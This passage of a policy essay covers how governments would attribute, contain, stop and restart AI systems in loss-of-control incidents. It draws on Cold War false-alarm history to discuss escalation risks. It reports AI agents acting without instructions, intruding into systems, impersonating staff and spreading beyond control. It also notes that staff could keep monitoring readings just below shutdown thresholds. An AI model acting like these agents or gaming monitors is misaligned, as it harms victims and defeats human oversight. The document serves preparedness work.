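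| Warning to stop | A government that can call off the operation | The accused government cannot comply, and its denials may look like lies. |
| Retaliation | A state that is responsible for the attack | A country that did nothing suffers an attack, and may hit back. |

A government can withdraw an indictment or a warning fairly easily, but sanctions do damage before they are lifted, and a military strike cannot be undone. An honest mistake about who was responsible does not excuse the government either. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a government may take countermeasures only against the state that wronged it, and according to the commission's commentary, a government that misjudges this acts at its own risk.

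### Senior officials and a robot insurgency

RAND, an American research organization, has run a two-hour exercise on this problem four times, using a scenario called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security.

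In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

In every run, players spent part of the first turn debating who was responsible. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They recognized that they could not prepare for a confrontation with China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. Uncertainty about further attacks also made them more inclined to act aggressively.

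Players then looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whatever the cause. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles.

Smith and colleagues do not count how many players suspected each culprit. The game also gave players the true cause after a week, but real investigators might not find it that soon. The exercise is therefore better evidence of how much depends on attribution than of how often officials would get it wrong.

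### How much one piece of evidence can change

Officials can revise a suspicion long before they can prove anything. Suppose they start out thinking that a hostile actor is nine times as likely as an uninstructed agent. If those are the only possibilities, the chance of a hostile actor is 90 percent. A developer then reports that the intrusion started and paused whenever its test runs did. Suppose that such a match is 20 times as likely if an uninstructed agent was responsible as it would be with a hostile actor. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

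odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence with a hostile actor / probability of the evidence with an uninstructed agent)

odds after = (9 / 1) × (1 / 20) = 9 / 20

chance of a hostile actor = 9 / (9 + 20) ≈ 31%

The numbers are invented, but they show how much one good match can change a confident first guess. A 31 percent chance is high enough to keep looking for a foreign intelligence service but much too low to justify retaliating against one. That figure covers all hostile actors, including criminals. If states made up 44 of every 77 hostile actors, as in the Congressional Research Service's lists, the chance that a hostile state was behind the incident would be about 18 percent.

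| Starting odds, hostile to uninstructed | Evidence | Chance of a hostile actor |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | None yet | 90% |
| 9 to 1 | Matching test runs (20 times likelier with an uninstructed agent) | 31% |
| 9 to 1 | Matching test runs, and no order to attack in anything the agent read (another 5 times) | 8% |
| 9 to 1 | Every major developer checks its records and finds no match (3 times likelier with a hostile actor) | 96% |
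| 99 to 1 | Matching test runs (20 times) | 83% |

The last row shows how much the starting odds matter. Officials who relied on older cases might well start near 99 to 1, because the Congressional Research Service's lists stop in 2024 and include only states and criminals. Those odds would be too high after the agents' escapes in the summer of 2026, at least for intrusions that an AI agent carried out.

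Officials can multiply the figures in this way only if each finding adds something new. A developer's log and a press statement based on that log count as one piece of evidence.

### Which evidence to look for

| Evidence | What it tells investigators |
|---|---|
| The developer's logs show the same commands at the same times | The agent did it. This does not yet show whether somebody was directing it. |
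| The intrusion starts and pauses with the developer's test runs | The same, and more strongly if it happens several times. |
| The victim's stolen credentials turn up in the agent's files | The same. This helped to settle the Hugging Face case. |
| The agent's instructions, and everything it read, contain no order to attack | Probably nobody directed it, if the records are complete. |
| The target suits the agent's task and would be of little use to a spy | Some support for an uninstructed agent. The Medicare agent was looking for spending on skin medicines. |
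| The intruder works at machine speed | An AI agent was probably involved. Claude worked just as fast for the people directing it in 2025. |
| The servers or the AI model come from a particular country | Very little about who was responsible. |

A spy who had taken over a developer's account could also leave the traces listed in the first three rows, so investigators also need the agent's instructions, which they may have to request from companies other than the developer. According to *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, agents in an evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch's site and impersonated its staff that October. Investigators could easily have mistaken the impersonation for the work of a human attacker.

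Somebody will usually have records of how the AI was used. Matt Tait, a former specialist at Britain's signals intelligence agency, points out in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) that the most capable models need what are in effect supercomputers, which exist almost only in data centers. Records are less likely to exist for smaller models, which someone may be able to run on ordinary equipment without keeping logs.

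### Forensic skill and secrecy

The existing attribution routine would be useful in an AI incident. Forensic specialists know how to reconstruct an intrusion and preserve the evidence, and AI has made them faster. Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an openly available model on its own computers. Government teams should have a suitable model ready before an incident.

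Intelligence agencies can contribute intercepted messages, which no developer has. These may show that a foreign service ordered the attack, or that its officers were surprised by it. A lack of relevant messages is weaker evidence that the service wasn't involved, since a careful service might leave nothing to intercept.

The same agencies' habit of secrecy could do harm. The FBI classified Solar Sunrise as secret from its early stages, according to its press guidance, though a technical publication still ran a fairly detailed report on February 13, 1998. In an AI incident, the people best able to recognize the agent would work for private companies, and most of them would not have security clearances. Officials who shut them out could remain at 90 percent in the calculation above for weeks.

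Investigators could share only a list of times, server names and account names with each major developer and testing firm, and ask whether anything matched. Each company could have a few employees with security clearances to handle questions that reveal more. A developer might still hide an embarrassing match, so investigators should ask for copies of the logs even if it reports none.

Investigators have studied Russian and Chinese hacking groups for years, but they would also have less experience with AI loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus even on the best warning signs.

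### What can start before anyone knows

Officials can usually contain an intrusion before they know who is behind it, if they save the logs first. Anthropic and Hugging Face both acted while they were still investigating. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them over ten days. Hugging Face closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials without knowing whose agents had broken in. In a spy case, it is sometimes sensible to wait and watch the intruder quietly, so that investigators can find every foothold and close them all at once. But an AI agent can do a great deal of damage while they watch.

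How much attribution a step needs depends on whom it could hurt if officials were wrong:

| Step | Attribution needed |
|---|---|
| Isolate affected systems, save logs, replace passwords, warn other likely victims, ask developers to check their records | None |
| Ask a company to pause a particular agent or block an account | A plausible link to that agent or account |
| Arrest somebody | Evidence against that person, to the usual legal standard |
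| Accuse a government, impose sanctions or expel diplomats | High confidence that the state was responsible, after developers have checked their records |
| Retaliate | The same, with positive evidence that somebody acting for the state directed the attack |

Officials can also warn every government not to exploit the crisis, since a general warning accuses nobody. But they should not claim high confidence that a state is responsible while an AI agent acting without instructions remains a plausible explanation. Only the companies that run such agents can do much to rule that out.

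## Stopping the AI system

An AI system runs on someone's computers, so stopping it usually means getting the owner to act. Officials can ask the owner to act, or order it if a law allows. The steps range from ending one agent's run, which affects almost nobody else, to restricting networks that whole countries use. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Step | Who can do it | How fast | Cost to bystanders |
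|---|---|---|---|
| End one run of an agent | The company running it | Seconds to minutes | Usually none beyond lost work |
| Withdraw a model from all users | Its developer, and any cloud companies that resell it | Minutes to hours | Everyone who depends on the model loses it |
| Cut off rented computers | The cloud company or the data center's owner | Minutes to hours, once somebody has found the right account | Other work on the same account or machines stops |
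| Isolate victims' networks | The victims | Minutes to disconnect, often days to reconnect | Patients, drivers or customers lose services |
| Restrict wider networks | Telephone and internet companies | Hours at best, and probably incomplete | Nearly everyone loses something |

The government's obvious first request is for the company to end the run. NIST, NSA and CISA already want companies to have a fast way to do this, and a company will usually agree because a pause does it little harm. But ending a run does not undo what the agent has done on other systems. For example, the agent in the Medicare portal had written files there that would have remained after OpenAI stopped it.

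### Withdrawing a model in 90 minutes

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could get a model withdrawn quickly. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and given a smaller group Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to suspend access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own employees.

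Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company switched off both models for everyone rather than try to sort users by nationality. The models stayed off for 18 days.

The government feared misuse because officials believed somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details. It also said that the software flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and that other companies' models could find them too. Administration officials said the company had not taken the concerns seriously when Amazon raised them, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Under Secretary Kessler, whose bureau sent the letter, told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", S&P Global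 reported. Neither side has published enough for an outsider to say who was right.

The harm to bystanders is clearer. Fable had hundreds of millions of users, by Anthropic's count. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned clients that companies that had built the models into their products risked losing service even if all their staff were American. Axios reported that the loss also weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which must have limited the damage. If officials had withdrawn everything the company offered, many customers would have had to find another supplier that evening.

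### Whether the law allows it

The June order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs an export license. According to the legal site Lawfare, such a letter binds the company immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. Just Security reported that Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case of the US applying export controls to a particular frontier model.

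It is doubtful whether the law stretches that far. Commerce relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence work by users in a short list of countries, and an essay in the Harvard Law Review found it odd that Commerce had cited it to restrict foreigners of every nationality. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether laws about transferring technology cover people who merely use it. Anthropic complied anyway, so in the first hours of an emergency a legally doubtful order may work as well as a sound one. A company that believed the order would ruin it might go to court instead.

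Export controls would also be a poor fit for a control incident, because they restrict who may use a model and do not require the company to stop running it. An agent could keep running in its developer's test systems as long as only Americans had access to them. The administration has since set up a framework for releasing new models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

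Officials could also consider the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense and require companies to fill defense orders first. They could use it to get computers or specialists for the response. The legal case for using it to shut down an AI system would be weaker. Government lawyers could argue that telling a data center to stop serving one customer counts as allocating its services, but presidents have mostly used the act to increase the supply of something. Most of its powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so officials would have to check that they were still in force.

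Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on a provider that refuses. But the procedure suits a dispute that lasts months, because it sets no emergency deadline and the Commission may first hold talks in which the provider offers commitments. The power also applies to models on the EU market, so it may not cover an unreleased model like the one in the Medicare case.

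British ministers have the broadest power on paper. Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, whether or not anyone intended it. Such damage includes disruption to communications, energy supplies and health services. Ministers must believe that the need is urgent and that existing law may be too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does, although ministers can make new ones. No British government has used this power, even during the Covid pandemic, so its limits are uncertain. It could plausibly support an order to a data center in Slough, but ministers would need the US government's help with one in Virginia.

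### Models with published weights

None of these powers can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. Users who download the weights have complete copies that run without further contact with the developer, so taking down the original file or canceling the license does not stop those copies.

In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but people had already made copies that it could not trace.

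Export controls may not help either. The Harvard Law Review essay points to an exception for software already in wide circulation, which Anthropic might have used for its own models and which seems to fit published weights even better. Somani and colleagues add that developers and officials find openly available models harder to monitor, because anyone can modify and run them with little oversight.

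Officials could not recall a model whose files were already public, but they could ask hosting sites to remove the files, which would reduce the number of new copies, and ask cloud companies to stop running the model for customers. They could also help likely victims fix the weaknesses it exploits. These steps are slower than a recall would be, so governments have more reason to test such models before release than after.

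### Rented computers

If an agent is running on rented computers, the cloud company can suspend the account. The company's terms of service almost certainly allow this, so a phone call may be enough. Finding the account and working out who else depends on it is harder. If an agent has taken over part of a hospital's cloud account, suspending the whole account would also shut down the hospital's records system, so the company should first look for the particular machines the agent is using.

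If the company refuses or cannot be found, American officials would probably go to a judge. In April 2021 the FBI got court permission to delete malicious files from hundreds of privately owned email servers without first telling the owners. That procedure is fast and tested, but it depends on evidence of a crime, and hacking crimes generally require that somebody acted knowingly or intentionally. In the first days, investigators could usually say truthfully that they suspected a human attacker, but not after the developer's logs showed that nobody had instructed the agent.

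Emergency economic powers would also be hard to apply to an American laboratory's agent running on American machines. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest, but only after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. A president could use it against a foreign company that rented computers to a dangerous agent.

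### When victims disconnect themselves

Victims do not need the government's permission to disconnect affected systems. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to disconnect theirs, as it did after the SolarWinds discovery, but it has no such general power over private companies. The energy secretary can order measures to protect the power grid once the president has declared a grid security emergency. But the law defines that emergency as a malicious electronic act, an electromagnetic pulse, a geomagnetic storm or a physical attack, and an AI agent acting without anyone's instructions does not clearly fit any of these categories.

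Disconnecting can also cut victims off from help. On November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It spread much faster than he intended and slowed machines until they were useless. The usual estimate is 6,000 infected computers, about a tenth of those online, though that figure began as a guess.

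Many sites disconnected from the network, and the Defense Department cut the mail links between its own network and the research network. This slowed the worm, but researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere were sending fixes over the same network. Disconnected sites were safe from new infections but could not receive the fixes, so their staff had to get instructions by telephone. Morris and a friend had also sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but according to the court that heard his appeal, the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

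Sites today have mobile phones and other ways to receive a file, but many of those depend on the internet too. Before disconnecting, a hospital or power company should know how it will get instructions and software, and how it will check that they are genuine.

In 2021, the shutdown of a fuel pipeline during a cyberattack affected millions of people who had nothing to do with the attack. Early on May 7, an employee of Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast, found a ransom note on the company's business computers. Staff did not know whether the attackers could reach the pipeline's controls, so they shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline in about 15 minutes.

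The company began restarting the pipeline on the evening of May 12, more than five days later, and needed several more days to get supplies back to normal. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and at the worst point more than 10,000 filling stations had no fuel. The average price of gasoline passed $3 a gallon for the first time since 2014. Investigators later found no evidence that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls.

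That does not make the shutdown a mistake, because on the first morning nobody could rule out that criminals might soon control a fuel pipeline. But much of the harm came from the shutdown itself and from panic buying, and a better barrier between the company's business computers and the pipeline would have made the shutdown less necessary. An operator that depends on an AI system should likewise find out in advance whether it can disconnect the AI and keep the plant running by hand.

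### Restricting wider networks

If an agent has spread to many places, officials may consider restricting the networks that connect them. Under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, the US president can proclaim a national emergency and then close radio stations and other devices that transmit by radio. The president can close facilities for wire communication only if there is a state or threat of war. Congress added the power over wire facilities in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor.

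The president would have a weaker claim over cables, which carry most internet traffic, than over the rest of the network, because a malfunctioning AI is not a war. It is also unclear whether a law about wire communication facilities covers data centers. The law's wording could give a White House that wanted this power a reason to describe a control incident as a foreign attack.

Besides its emergency regulations, Britain has a narrower power under section 132 of the Communications Act 2003. A minister can order the telecommunications regulator to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network, on grounds of public safety or national security. In the EU, such decisions are mainly up to the member states.

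The most extreme case is an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines whether the United States could stop such an AI, and considers only measures that Washington might take alone and at short notice.

| Last-resort option | Feasibility | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulses would damage electronics on the ground | Very uncertain. Buildings shield computers, and covering a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 explosions. | Massive, especially to power supplies. Other nuclear states might think they were under attack and retaliate. |
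| Shutting down the global internet | Probably never complete, because the internet has so many alternative routes and owners | Severe for finance, public safety and industry. It would slow or contain the AI without removing it. |
| Specialized AI tools that compete with the rogue AI for computers or remove it | Speculative, though relatively more likely to work than the other two | Potentially smaller, but people might lose control of the tools as well. |

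Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning with other countries. His study is preliminary and leaves out local measures, such as dividing networks into separate parts or cutting power to a data center. He suggests these would probably be better wherever officials can identify the target. That is a good reason to keep records of what each large data center is running. Speed also matters, because Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

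### Automatic halts

A shutdown can wait for an official's approval, or somebody can authorize it in advance for when a stated condition is met. Stock markets have used the second method since the crash of 1987. American exchanges stop all trading when the S&P 500 share index falls far enough below the previous day's close:

| Fall in the index | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7 percent | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is already 3:25 p.m. or later |
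| 13 percent | The same |
| 20 percent | Trading stops for the rest of the day, whatever the time |

Trading halted under the 7 percent rule on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Nobody had to call a regulator, and traders knew the rule beforehand.

Published thresholds may cause what economists call a magnet effect. As prices approach the limit, traders may rush to sell before the halt and so trigger it. China introduced halts at 5 and 7 percent in January 2016. On the fourth day of trading, prices reached both thresholds within half an hour of the opening, and regulators suspended the rule that night, blaming a magnet effect at least in part. The US exchanges studied the halts of March 2020 and found no significant magnet effect. The Chinese thresholds were closer together and easier to reach in an ordinary bad week, which may explain much of the difference.

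An AI developer might feel a similar pull if a certain monitoring reading triggered an automatic shutdown, because its staff would have a reason to keep the reading just below the threshold. AI monitoring also lacks a measure that everyone agrees on, as they do on the level of a market index. Governments could publish what happens at each threshold while keeping the exact signals confidential.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidental losses of control, such as several AI systems interacting faster than people can follow. Disconnecting the systems should end the problem. For an AI that deliberately resists human control, he prefers a planned series of escalating measures, each properly authorized, because the AI would adapt to whatever people did. The distinction makes sense, but in the first hour officials may have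 only a provisional idea of which kind of incident they face. Estimating the harm from a mistake is easier at that point than settling that question.

### The break-even probability

Let W be the cost of shutting down a harmless system, and L the extra damage that a dangerous one does while officials wait for approval. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real. Shutting down at once is cheaper on average when:

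p × L > (1 − p) × W

The two sides are equal at the break-even probability:

p = W / (W + L)

Suppose a mistaken withdrawal of a model costs its users $20 million a day, and officials can reverse it after one day. Suppose also that approval takes six hours, and that a dangerous agent does $30 million of damage an hour, so L is $180 million. Then:

p = 20 / (20 + 180) = 10%

With these invented figures, a government should authorize the shutdown in advance if at least one alarm in ten is real. In the earlier false-alarm calculation, half the reports were real when developers waited for confirmation, about 14 percent when they reported on reasonable belief, and about 2 percent when they reported on any suspicion. An automatic shutdown would therefore be worthwhile at the first two thresholds but not at the third.

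The result depends heavily on how quickly someone can reverse a mistake. If a mistaken withdrawal lasted 18 days, as the one in June 2026 did, W would be $360 million and the break-even probability would rise to 67 percent. This is a strong argument for making every automatic shutdown expire after a day or so unless a named official renews it.

A company needs much less certainty to take a narrow step, such as ending a single run. If ending the run costs $100,000 and prevents the same damage, it is worth doing when the probability of that damage is above about 1 in 1,800. The company should therefore let its systems end a run on slight suspicion.

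The assumption that the official always decides correctly after six hours favors human approval. The calculation also omits deaths and other harm that is hard to price. For restrictions on wider networks, W is too large and uncertain for the decision to rest on a formula, so the president or prime minister should approve them in person.

### Conditions for restarting

Restarting is often harder than stopping, and planners tend to neglect it. Colonial Pipeline needed 15 minutes to shut down its pipeline and more than five days to restart it. In 2022 the federal pipeline regulator proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million, alleging that the company's poor preparation for a manual restart had contributed to the fuel shortages.

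On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed named organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure to use Anthropic's Mythos 5 again. Anthropic's Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

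Letting the defenders of hospitals and power companies back in first was sensible. The conditions are a weaker model for the next case because they are promises about future conduct. Axios noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concern. After a control incident, officials should want evidence that the particular problem is gone. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that, in a loss of control, people who relax containment before removing the threat are back where they started.

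Before a developer restarts an agent or a withdrawn model, it should be able to show that:

1. Investigators know what the agent did and which access it used, and the companies concerned have closed that access.
2. Staff have accounted for every running copy, and for every account and password that the agent obtained.
3. Somebody outside the company has tested the fix on the same kind of task.
4. The restart will begin with a few users or tasks, under closer monitoring than before.
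5. A named official or executive has approved the restart and can stop it again at once.

The second condition may be impossible to meet fully, since nobody can prove that no copy exists on a forgotten machine. Officials can wait a long time for better evidence if waiting only delays one laboratory's project, but they cannot wait as long to reconnect a hospital. They should therefore reconnect the victims' networks first and monitor them closely, while keeping the agent off.

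## Preventing misreading by armed forces and other governments

Foreign governments will be watching while officials try to stop an AI system, and they may see only the parts of the response that look like preparations for war, such as military networks going offline or forces moving to a higher state of alert.

### What happens when forces go on alert

A military alert starts many units' routines at once. The United States ranks its alert levels from DEFCON 5, the peacetime level, to DEFCON 1. On October 22, 1962, as President Kennedy told the public about the missiles in Cuba, American forces went to DEFCON 3. Two days later Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, went to DEFCON 2. It dispersed its bombers to other airfields and kept dozens of armed B-52s in the air around the clock. Its commander announced the change in an uncoded radio message that the Soviets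 could hear.

Leaders partly want rivals to notice an alert, since it warns them that a surprise attack would fail. But leaders know only roughly what their own units will do during one, as Allison's model would predict. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied the records of the 1962 alert for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found a series of mishaps that nobody in Washington had intended.

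When the alert began during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California put nuclear warheads on most of the test missiles there. They left one unarmed because it was due for a test flight, and on October 26 they launched it over the Pacific on schedule. The danger arose because nobody had reconsidered the test schedule when the alert began, and no American procedure stopped the launch. It helped that the Soviet Union did not yet have satellites that could detect a missile launch. Rivals have them today.

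The next day, on another scheduled flight, Captain Charles Maultsby flew a U-2 from Alaska toward the North Pole to collect traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights made it hard for him to navigate by the stars, and he strayed over the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him. The American fighters sent to meet him carried nuclear air-to-air missiles in place of their ordinary ones, as the alert procedures required. Rescue staff in Alaska guided Maultsby home by radio, and the Soviet fighters could not climb high enough to reach him. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

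On October 28, operators at a radar station in Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. They had been running a test tape of such a launch when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Another unit normally told them when to expect satellites, but it was doing other work because of the crisis. NORAD learned that the report was false when nothing exploded.

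The missile test and the U-2 flight were routine work that continued during an alert. At Moorestown, the alert interrupted routine work that the operators depended on. A government that raises its alert level during an AI incident therefore needs to know which routine work it should cancel and which it must keep running.

### False warnings from 1979 to 1995

| Event | Routine that caused the danger | What stopped it |
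|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 9, 1979 | Staff ran a training tape of a Soviet attack on a computer connected to the live warning system. | Officers checked with the radar and satellite sites, which had seen nothing. |
| NORAD, June 3, 1980 | Equipment constantly sent out test messages with a missile count of zero. A faulty chip replaced some zeros with twos. | Officers saw that the counts made no sense and that no sensor supported them. |
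| Soviet satellite warning center, September 26, 1983 | Software reported sunlight on high clouds as five American missile launches. | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, and ground radar later saw nothing. |
| Russia, January 25, 1995 | Norway had announced a research rocket in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. | The crews kept tracking the rocket until they could see that it was not heading for Russia. |

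Before anyone canceled them, some of these warnings set off further routines. In 1979 fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard, and in 1980 bomber crews started their engines.

Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellites. He kept a false report from reaching Soviet commanders during a very tense month, in which Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on September 1. The commanders would probably have waited for ground radar before launching anything, so the popular claim that he saved the world alone is probably overstated.

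Norway had told about 30 countries that it would launch a rocket to study the northern lights. Russian President Boris Yeltsin said the day after the launch that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Experts disagree about how serious the danger was, but as in the Medicare case, a correct warning had reached the government without reaching the people who needed it.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

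Sociologists and political scientists draw opposite lessons from such cases. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems with complex interactions and tight coupling will have serious accidents however well people run them. Complex interactions means that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot easily see, and tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly that there is little time to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. Safety devices can make matters worse because they add more parts that interact.

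Sagan applied this argument to nuclear weapons. In 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed on the ice near Thule, Greenland. It had been monitoring the early-warning radar there so that commanders would know whether a loss of contact meant an attack. If the plane had hit the radar or a bomb had gone off, commanders could have mistaken the crash for an attack, the kind of error the flight was meant to prevent.

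A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organizations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. In their high reliability theory, they attribute this safety record to backup systems, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and junior staff with the authority to act. For example, a sailor on a carrier's deck can stop a landing.

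On this view, the record of false warnings is encouraging. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in 1980 that NORAD had 151 fairly serious false alarms in 18 months. Only four led to a higher alert for bomber or missile crews, and none led to an attack. Officers checked each warning against data from other sensors, as their training required. After 1979, the Air Force also built a separate site for running tests.

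Sagan reads the same record much more pessimistically. A test tape caused a false warning in 1962, and another did in 1979. The chip failed only about seven months later, so fixing one fault had not made the system safe. Organizations also learn poorly from mistakes that embarrass them. Petrov said his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in his log during the alarm.

La Porte replied that his group had described how a few unusual organizations worked and had never promised that others could match them. The absence of an accidental war cannot settle the dispute. Even if none of 151 independent alarms led to nuclear war, the chance of war from each could still be as high as about 2 percent, by a common statistical rule. That risk would be far too high. Most of the alarms also came in calm periods.

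For now, Perrow and Sagan are the safer guides to AI incidents. AI agents act fast and use software in ways its designers did not expect, so both of Perrow's conditions apply. The organizations the Berkeley group studied became reliable by doing the same work thousands of times, and no government has had that much practice with control incidents. Those organizations' methods are still the best available, especially independent checks and letting a junior officer call a halt.

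### An AI agent in a rival's networks

Suppose an American company's AI agent gets into the control network of a Chinese power company during a test. The Chinese defenders would see a skilled intruder working at machine speed from American data centers and exploring equipment that could cut off a city's power. They would have no obvious way to tell that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

American officials have interpreted similar evidence as preparation for war. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI warned that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon was hiding in the networks of American power, water and transportation companies so that it could disrupt them during a crisis. Chinese officials who found an American agent in their own grid could easily reach the same conclusion about Washington.

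The danger would be greater in a military network. An intruder who can read a command system may also be able to disable it, and a government that fears losing control of its forces has a reason to use them early. China's leaders would be especially worried if they found the agent in a system linked to nuclear weapons, whatever it was doing there.

Washington would deny any part in the intrusion, but governments also deny operations they have ordered. In May 1960, American officials said that a missing U-2 was a weather research plane. Khrushchev then revealed that the Soviet Union had captured the pilot alive.

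The Bayes' rule calculation from the attribution stage shows why a denial counts for so little. Suppose Chinese officials think a deliberate attack is nine times as likely as an accident. An innocent government would always deny the attack, and a guilty one would deny it 90 percent of the time:

odds after a denial = 9 × (0.9 / 1) = 8.1, or an 89% chance of an attack

Now suppose the American government also explains how the agent got in, hands over the list of accounts it used, and has the developer stop it at a time announced beforehand. A guilty government would rarely do this, because its spies would lose access that they had worked hard to get. If a guilty government would do it 5 percent of the time and an innocent one 80 percent:

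odds after disclosure = 9 × (0.05 / 0.8) ≈ 0.56, or a 36% chance of an attack

These invented figures illustrate that a message persuades mainly through details that a guilty government would hurt itself by revealing. But suspicion is still high at 36 percent, so officials should expect to send more than one message.

An honest denial can also be wrong. Before OpenAI discovered what its agent had done in the Medicare portal, the American government could have sincerely told Australia that no American company was involved. Officials should therefore say only that the government did not order the intrusion and that they are asking developers to check their records.

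### Errors in one's own warnings

AI can also mislead the armed forces that use it. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report spread through the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East supposedly carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how the military began planning to act. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to examine the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) reports that officials found the error shortly before the planned operation.

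The chatbot was doing what the analyst had asked, so this was not a control incident. The danger came from the routine for distributing intelligence, which sent a chatbot's guess to many commands as though it were a finding. Somebody eventually checked the claim, but very late. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues more generally that current AI can speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information.

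An agent that got into a warning network could do something harder to catch. In 1979 and 1980, officers could check the warning against a second source that the error had not touched. That protection shrinks if one fault can affect both sources. Let q be the chance that one warning system shows a false attack on a given day, and let b be the share of such errors that affect both systems at once. Then:

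chance that both are wrong ≈ b × q + ((1 − b) × q)²

Suppose q is 1 in 1,000. If the two systems never share a fault, both will be wrong on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If they share a tenth of their faults, it will happen about once in 27 years. These numbers are also invented, but even a small overlap removes most of the benefit of a second system.

Commanders should keep at least one way to check a warning without using the software that produced it, such as telephoning the radar crew. During a known AI incident, they should be slower to believe a warning that comes only from a screen. A rival might try to exploit that doubt, so commanders should check these warnings more carefully rather than ignore them.

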